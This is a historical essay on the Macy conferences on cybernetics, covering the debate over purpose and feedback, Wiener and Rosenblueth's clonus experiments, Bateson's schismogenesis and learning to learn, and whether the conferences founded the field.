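Purposeful behaviour is teleological if signals from the goal guide it while it is happening. A snake's strike at a frog is purposeful but not teleological, because it is over before new information from the eyes could reach the muscles. This example is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. Teleological behaviour may or may not be predictive. An amoeba follows whatever attracts it, while a cat runs to where the mouse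 is going to be. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires second-order prediction, since the thrower must foresee the paths of both the target and the stone.

Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that scientists had been right to reject causes that lie in the future, but had also discarded the useful idea of purpose. Their definition of purpose doesn't require a future cause, because the present error controls the behaviour, as in a thermostat. A teleological system can also be deterministic.

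They argued that purpose is a physiological fact as well as a convenient description. A person chooses the goal and not the movements, as in the pencil example. They thought this might explain why physiologists had learned so little about voluntary action by stimulating the brain's motor areas, since the experimenter sets off the output pathways but not a purpose.

### Taylor's objections

The philosopher Richard Taylor thought the definitions were much too loose. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he pointed out that a completely motionless object exhibits "behaviour" under the paper's definition if other things are moving around it. He also complained that the paper never defines "correlation", although its definition of a goal depends on the word. In ordinary usage, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relationship, which is a very weak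 requirement. A clock whose spring has run down has reached a final condition and stands in some relationship to the wall behind it, but stopping was not its purpose.

Rosenblueth and Wiener, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, replied that there was little in their paper to which Taylor did not "emphatically object". They asked whether the analysis of a car following a man to run him down would be importantly different if automatic sensors and controls were steering it instead of a driver. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that only something with a mind can behave purposefully, but it does not make the definition of a goal any more precise. Taylor answered that, whatever is true of other people's purposes, nobody has to observe his own behaviour to discover what he is trying to do. This was an awkward objection to a paper that had based the concept of purpose on people's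 awareness of their own voluntary activity.

A goal that does not exist is a more serious problem. Someone digging for treasure that nobody buried has a purpose, but the treasure cannot send signals or stand in any relationship to the digger. The natural solution is to place the goal inside the system, as a setting or description. A thermostat set to 30 degrees has that temperature as its goal even if the furnace is too weak to reach it. Negative feedback still works, since the system can compare its present state with the setting. But the observer now has to know something about what is inside, which the 1943 paper had deliberately left out. Wimsatt, in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, also takes the objections of Taylor and others to be mainly about these "black box" assumptions. The objections damage the claim that purpose can be defined entirely from the outside much more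 than the idea that many systems pursue their goals through negative feedback.

### Neurosis and energy

Kubie spoke about behaviour that continues without reaching its goal. The American Society for Cybernetics reports that he emphasised compulsive repetition in neurosis, and that his Freudian references to "energy" set off much discussion. The Society's account does not record who objected or what they said.

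McCulloch later summarised Kubie's view as holding that the core of every neurosis is a process repeating in a closed loop. A healthy person who washes his hands stops when they are clean, because the result feeds back and ends the action. If the urge came from a reverberating circuit, washing might have no effect on it, and the person would soon start again. McCulloch thought surgery gave this some support. Frontal lobotomy had helped some obsessive-compulsive patients, at least temporarily, and he took this to mean that it had partly interrupted a loop. But a lobotomy cuts a great many connections, so a patient's improvement does not show that a loop was among them, or that other neuroses involve loops.

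Freud had described mental energy as something that builds up and needs an outlet. Engineers disliked this idea because it doesn't fit machines like a ship's steering engine, where steam moves the rudder and the wheel only adjusts the valves. The force on the rudder depends very little on the effort of turning the wheel. Wiener had made the general point on the first afternoon, when he said that because feedback needs little power, control engineering is a branch of communication engineering and its basic concept is the message. Sugimoto notes that Wiener had put this idea in a secret report in 1942, but only a few dozen people with clearance had seen it.

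Even the 1943 paper had described feedback, in the broad sense, as the return of some of a machine's output energy to its input. According to McCulloch, by the end of its first five meetings the group had abandoned this view and come to think that negative feedback depends on information about how the action has gone so far, and that the amount of energy returned is unimportant. He does not say when they agreed on this, so it would be wrong to treat it as a conclusion of the March 1946 meeting, although Wiener was already arguing for it then. Kubie's theory did not depend on energy in any case. A loop keeps repeating because of how it is connected, and the nerve cells themselves supply the energy for each impulse.

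### Clonus in cats

That summer Wiener went to the National Institute of Cardiology in Mexico City, where he and Rosenblueth tried to measure a feedback loop in an animal. They chose clonus, a rapid series of contractions that a tap can start in a muscle under load. In a stretch reflex, when a muscle lengthens, its sense organs signal the spinal cord, which signals the muscle to contract. If clonus is hunting in this reflex, engineers' methods should predict its frequency.

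They used the quadriceps, the large muscle at the front of a cat's thigh. They removed the cat's higher brain centres from the circuit, and in later experiments cut the spinal cord at the chest. Then they detached one end of the muscle and fixed it to a lever under a known tension. In many cases they also gave the cat strychnine to strengthen its reflexes. They increased the load until a tap set off clonus, and recorded the contractions and the muscle's electrical activity. They noted how the frequency and size of the oscillations, and the level around which they occurred, varied with the load and the cat's condition.

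The frequency depended less on the load than Wiener and Rosenblueth had expected, and mainly on the properties of the loop itself, which ran from the motor nerve to the muscle and its sense organs, then back through the sensory nerve and the spinal cord. But the loop was far from linear, meaning that the effect of two inputs together was not the sum of their separate effects. Inhibition, for example, works more like multiplication. Complete inhibition multiplies the response by zero, and partial inhibition multiplies it by a small number. They therefore used the logarithm of the number of impulses per second, which turns multiplication into addition. This made the loop much closer to linear, so they could apply the engineers' methods.

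They measured how single impulses travelled through the parts of the loop and used the results to calculate a frequency of about 13.9 contractions per second. The observed frequencies ranged from 7 to 30, but most were between about 12 and 17. Wiener called this agreement excellent under the circumstances. The calculated figure is impressively close to the usual frequency of clonus, given that it came from measurements of single impulses, but one value cannot explain why the observed frequencies varied more than fourfold. The experiment also did not test the theory of the cerebellum, since clonus is a spinal reflex and the cat was not trying to do anything.

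Wiener and Rosenblueth presented the results at the second Macy conference that autumn, but they had worked in a hurry and did not want to publish without repeating the experiments. They were still repeating them in 1947, and Wiener acknowledged that the attempt at confirmation "might amount to a refutation". McCulloch later praised the quantitative analysis they completed with Pitts. It showed that the nerve cells relaying the reflex fell into three groups with different typical thresholds, two of them large and one smaller.

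## Feedback in the social sciences, and the meetings that followed

The social scientists had nothing comparable to the physiologists' method of measuring a feedback loop by fixing a cat's muscle to a lever. Bateson argued in his talk that the social sciences badly needed sound theory. The American Society for Cybernetics reports that he illustrated this with examples from his fieldwork of the 1930s, but does not specify which ones. He had worked among the Iatmul of New Guinea and then, with Mead, in Bali. The essays he collected in *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* (1972) show the material he could draw on.

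In 1935 Bateson had attacked a plan to sort a people's customs into economic, religious and other kinds. When one man buys another a drink, the act distributes goods, gives pleasure and strengthens the group, and it also happens "because it is Saturday evening in the Blue Boar". Bateson thought "economic" and "religious" were points of view from which an anthropologist describes a custom, not separate parts of a culture. In 1949 he wrote that social scientists' hypotheses were so vague that "rarely can we imagine any crucial instance" that would test them. His own concept of ethos, the emotional character of a culture, had helped him understand the Iatmul, but he admitted that it might be useless to anyone else.

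### Schismogenesis

Bateson had one idea that fitted the meeting's subject very well. He called it schismogenesis, a process in which two people or groups provoke each other into ever stronger behaviour. In the symmetrical kind, both sides do the same thing, as when each answers boasting with more boasting. In the complementary kind, they do different things that reinforce each other, as when one side's submission encourages the other to be more assertive, which produces more submission. Writing in 1935, he saw the first kind in the rivalry between European nations and the second in the new dictatorships, where a dictator's associates pushed him into growing pride.

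This is positive feedback, although Bateson did not yet call it that. By 1949 he had borrowed the engineers' word "regenerative" for a circle in which an increase in A causes an increase in B, and so on round to a further increase in A. A circle corrects itself only if it has an odd number of links where an increase causes a decrease, but Bateson called a circle self-corrective if it had at least one. Two such links cancel out. If A's assertiveness reduces B's, and B's reduces A's, a small rise in A's lowers B's, which lets A's rise further.

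Much depends on the strength of the replies. If, for illustration, the first boast has strength 1 and each reply is k times as strong as the boast it answers, the nth reply has strength kⁿ.

| Replies | k = 1.2 | k = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 2.49 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 6.19 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 38.34 | 0.01 |

When k = 1.2, the boasting doubles about every four replies. When k = 0.8, every boast still provokes another, but the exchange dies out unless someone else interferes. If an outside irritation adds 1 to the strength of every reply, the boasting rises towards 5, because 0.8 × 5 + 1 = 5. The two sides still amplify the irritation fivefold, so the feedback is weakly positive, not negative.

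Bateson's suggestions about what restrains schismogenesis can be read as ways of reducing k. A squire's relationship with his villagers is mostly complementary, but a single game of village cricket each year, in which they compete as equals, may do a disproportionate amount to ease tension between them. Two groups that regularly exchange sago for fish come to depend on each other. A common enemy can also unite two groups, but this risks starting a new schismogenesis with the enemy.

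Bateson tried to make the theory mathematical with Lewis Fry Richardson's equations for arms races. As he summarises them, each side arms at a rate proportional to the other's lead. But this would end the race, because the side that is behind catches up, the lead shrinks to zero and both stop. To keep the race going, each side has to aim to be ahead of the other, as in the column for 1.2. Bateson was also unhappy with curves that rise forever, because he thought human contests more often build to a climax and then release the tension.

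Bateson found a counterexample in Bali, where he saw almost no schismogenesis among adults. He thought the Balinese learned in childhood to distrust it. A mother would tease her child into excitement and then let her attention wander just as the child flung its arms around her neck. Two men who had quarrelled could register the quarrel with the Rajah's local representative, agreeing that whichever of them spoke to the other would pay a fine or make an offering. This did not reconcile them, but Bateson thought it probably kept the quarrel at its existing level.

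McCulloch later called the stability of isolated communities the most complex case of negative feedback the group had heard about. The anthropologists had described interlocking rules about kinship, forms of address, bullying, praise and even eating, though he does not say at which meeting. By his own definition, negative feedback has to push back harder as the deviation grows, and a custom can keep the peace without doing this. Bateson does not show that the Balinese procedure responded more strongly to a bad quarrel than to a mild one.

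### Learning to learn

In March Bateson also distinguished learning from learning to learn, and asked the group whether a computer could do either, and how. He had worked out the distinction in 1942, in a comment on a paper by Mead. She had warned that using social science to manipulate people into a planned society would lead to a totalitarian one, even if the planners meant well. She wanted planners to look for the value of an action in the action itself, not in some distant goal. Bateson asked how anyone acquires such a general habit of thought, and concluded that these habits are by-products of ordinary learning. When a government trains children to spy on their parents, for example, the experience also affects their attitude to authority for the rest of their lives.

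He also described how to measure learning to learn in a laboratory. People who memorise one list of nonsense syllables after another get better at it. An experimenter could give them ten attempts at each list and then record how much they remember. If they remember 40 per cent of the first list, 55 per cent of the fifth and 65 per cent of the tenth (invented figures), that improvement from list to list is learning to learn, whereas improvement over the ten attempts at a single list is simple learning.

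The American Society for Cybernetics records no answer to his question about computers, but McCulloch and Pitts sketched a mechanism for simple learning in a paper for a symposium that October. Suppose one nerve cell can make a second fire, but a third cell can't quite do so. If the third is active while the first is firing the second, the connection from the third to the second grows until the third can fire the second by itself. A dog could learn this way to salivate at a bell that rings whenever food arrives. McCulloch and Pitts had no direct evidence for such growth, and Lorente de Nó preferred the idea that unused connections shrink. The rule also would not explain learning to learn, because it works the same way on the hundredth occasion as on the first.

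Mead is one of the most famous attendees, but little is known about what she did there. The society doesn't mention a talk by her or quote her, and her notes are unreadable. Transcripts of the later conferences show her answering sweeping claims, including Kubie's, with exceptions from other cultures. She may well have done the same in March 1946.

In *For God's Sake, Margaret*, a 1976 interview with the editor Stewart Brand, Mead and Bateson looked back on the conferences. Mead said that psychologists had put too much emphasis on differences in temperament, as if a mother simply responded to a quiet or hyperactive baby. She credited the conferences with helping to show that mother and child form a system, in which what the child has learned becomes the stimulus for what the mother does next.

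### Economics and politics

Wiener and von Neumann claimed in March that their theories would be useful in economics and political science. Von Neumann had some grounds for this, since he and Oskar Morgenstern had recently published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. But the members included no economist or political scientist to question him, and according to the society none attended any of the ten conferences.

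McCulloch recalled that members with an interest in economics and opinion polls used feedback to explain market fluctuations, arms races and the banter that leads boys and roosters to fight. In such causal loops it is hard to tell what is causing what. Wiener's solution was to compare two series of figures at different time lags. For example, if high pork prices tend to be followed a year later by large herds of pigs, and large herds six months later by low prices, this would suggest that each affects the other. The method requires the correlation to be less than perfect, because perfectly correlated series contain the same information.

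It also requires a lot of data. If prices go through a cycle every four years, forty years of figures cover only ten cycles, and a war or a new technology may have changed the market in that time. McCulloch reports that Wiener doubted whether his method would work on social problems, because the available runs of data were too short.

McCulloch does not date this doubt, but the difficulty was already clear in 1946. In their October paper, McCulloch and Pitts said that Wiener's method could detect feedback in anthropology and sociology, given long enough runs of data. Collecting these would take years, and until then nobody could determine whether negative feedback explains the stability of groups. McCulloch and Pitts nevertheless wanted a world society with enough negative feedback to prevent another and perhaps final war, though they denied any wish to "reinfect a convalescent sociology"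 with the urge to improve the world.

They also challenged economists' assumption that all values have a common measure. In experiments they cited, nearly all rats deprived of both food and sex preferred food to sex. The same rats preferred sex to avoiding pain, and avoiding pain to food. No single scale of value can produce this circle, because the rats would have to value food more highly than itself. McCulloch and Pitts suggested that each need has its own feedback circuit, and that connections between the circuits determine which one wins.

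### Ethics and a common language

Northrop wanted the group to go beyond explaining preferences and work on a theory of what people ought to do, grounded in scientific principles and evidence. The members showed little interest, and he rarely spoke at later meetings. In a 2003 critical essay on the conferences for the American Society for Cybernetics, Randall Whitaker writes that Northrop found the group disdainful of academic philosophy.

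The society reports no objections to Northrop's proposal, but an obvious one is that feedback explains how a system pursues a goal, not whether it should. A torpedo's feedback circuits can guide it to its target, but they don't determine whether anyone should have fired it. Northrop would have needed a further argument to get from what people pursue to what they should pursue.

Frank's request was easier to accept. He said the members needed a more general language than their own disciplines provided to develop their shared ideas, and Fremont-Smith repeated the point at the opening of each conference. Progress was slow. In October McCulloch and Pitts remarked that people had struggled to follow quite simple arguments because they first had to learn each other's vocabularies. In 1953 McCulloch was still complaining of a "babel of laboratory slangs and technical jargons".

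In the 1976 interview, Mead and Bateson complained that Lewin, who had died almost thirty years earlier, had misunderstood the word "feedback" and spread the mistake through international conferences. According to them, he thought it meant going back to a group afterwards and telling its members what had happened. They were a little hard on him, because this can be feedback in the engineers' sense, though only when the members act differently because of what they hear. Information about their behaviour has then returned and affected what they do next.

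### The later meetings

Lazarsfeld proposed a separate meeting to introduce social scientists to the new ideas. Bateson organised it for September 1946 as "Teleological Mechanisms in Society", and Wiener and von Neumann came to explain their work. Two leading sociologists, Talcott Parsons and Robert Merton, attended, although neither ever came to a main conference. Participants asked the main group to clarify two terms, "Gestalt" and "field". Gestalt psychologists held that people perceive organised wholes rather than collections of separate sensations. They had borrowed "field" from physics, where it means a region where forces act at every point.

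The members took up the request at the second conference that October, but their discussion mainly showed how little they agreed about either word. Lewin explained his own version of field theory at length. Harrower, asked to define "field", declined because her teacher Kurt Koffka and his fellow Gestalt psychologist Wolfgang Köhler had disagreed about it. The group decided to wait for Köhler himself. Bateson and Northrop wrote to McCulloch afterwards to question this decision. Bateson feared that a quarrel within psychology would take over the conferences, and Northrop wanted to concentrate on neurophysiology and mathematics.

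Immediately after the second conference, Frank held a symposium on teleological mechanisms at the New York Academy of Sciences, with Wiener, McCulloch, Hutchinson and the physiologist Livingston as the main speakers. The Academy published the papers in 1948, which gave outsiders some access to the group's ideas while the Foundation was not publishing transactions.

Lewin died shortly before the third conference, in March 1947, and Köhler cancelled his visit. When Köhler spoke that October, Pitts and McCulloch attacked his theory as having no empirical basis. Harrower was so disappointed by Köhler's reception that she threatened to resign, and by 1949 she had. Another guest, the psychoanalyst Erik Erikson, was uncomfortable with all the talk of machines, and members blocked a proposal to make him a member. Von Neumann had the geneticist Max Delbrück invited to the fifth conference, in spring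 1948, which gave its first day to language. Delbrück later called the conference "vacuous in the extreme and positively inane".

In the summer of 1947 Wiener named the subject "cybernetics", from the Greek word for a steersman, and his book of that title came out in 1948. The Macy group adopted the word at its sixth conference, in March 1949. Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian physicist who had just joined and become editor of the proceedings, found the conferences' official title too long for his limited English. He suggested using Wiener's word, and the members agreed enthusiastically. Von Foerster remembered that Wiener was so moved that he left the room to hide his tears.

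From then on the group met once a year, and the Foundation published transactions of the last five conferences. Neither Wiener nor von Neumann attended any of the last three. At the tenth, in 1953, McCulloch tried to list what everyone had agreed on, and said the most notable agreement was that "we have learned to know one another a bit better".

### Whether the conferences founded cybernetics

*The Macy Conferences on Cybernetics Occur*, from History of Information, presents the conferences as laying the foundations for a general science of the human mind. *A Short History of Cybernetics in the United States* (Umpleby, 2008) also begins the history of the field with them. But Ranulph Glanville's *A Cybernetic Musing All the 8s* credits Wiener with founding the subject by publishing his book.

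Whitaker entirely rejects the usual story that the Macy conferences were the birthplace of cybernetics, calling them a "breeding ground" instead. In his view, Frank, Mead and Bateson were already excited about the ideas in 1942, and the ten conferences added little except the name and some information theory. He also doubts that the members were trying to create a discipline. They remained mathematicians or psychologists throughout, and they adopted the name largely to make things easier for von Foerster, whose English was limited.

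Whitaker's exception for information theory is large. According to McCulloch, the group's shift of attention from energy to information led it to computers, coding, memory and language. These topics took up much of the later programme and could not have come from Rosenblueth's 1942 talk. Most did not originate at the conferences either. The nerve nets and von Neumann's computer design were older than the series, and the engineer Claude Shannon, whose information theory the group discussed, attended only three conferences.

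The conferences repeatedly brought these separate lines of work to the same people over seven years. Whitaker suggests that Frank, Mead and Bateson might have spread the ideas through the social sciences anyway, only more slowly. That is possible for feedback, but it seems less likely for computing machines and nerve nets.

It is more doubtful whether the result was a new science. Umpleby reports that American universities set up a few cybernetics programmes, which usually closed when their founders retired or died. He suggests that the movement may never have been unified, because its members did not agree on fundamentals and stayed in their own disciplines. Mead was disappointed. In 1968 she said that the group had expected to go on to real interdisciplinary research in a shared language, but "the whole thing fragmented".
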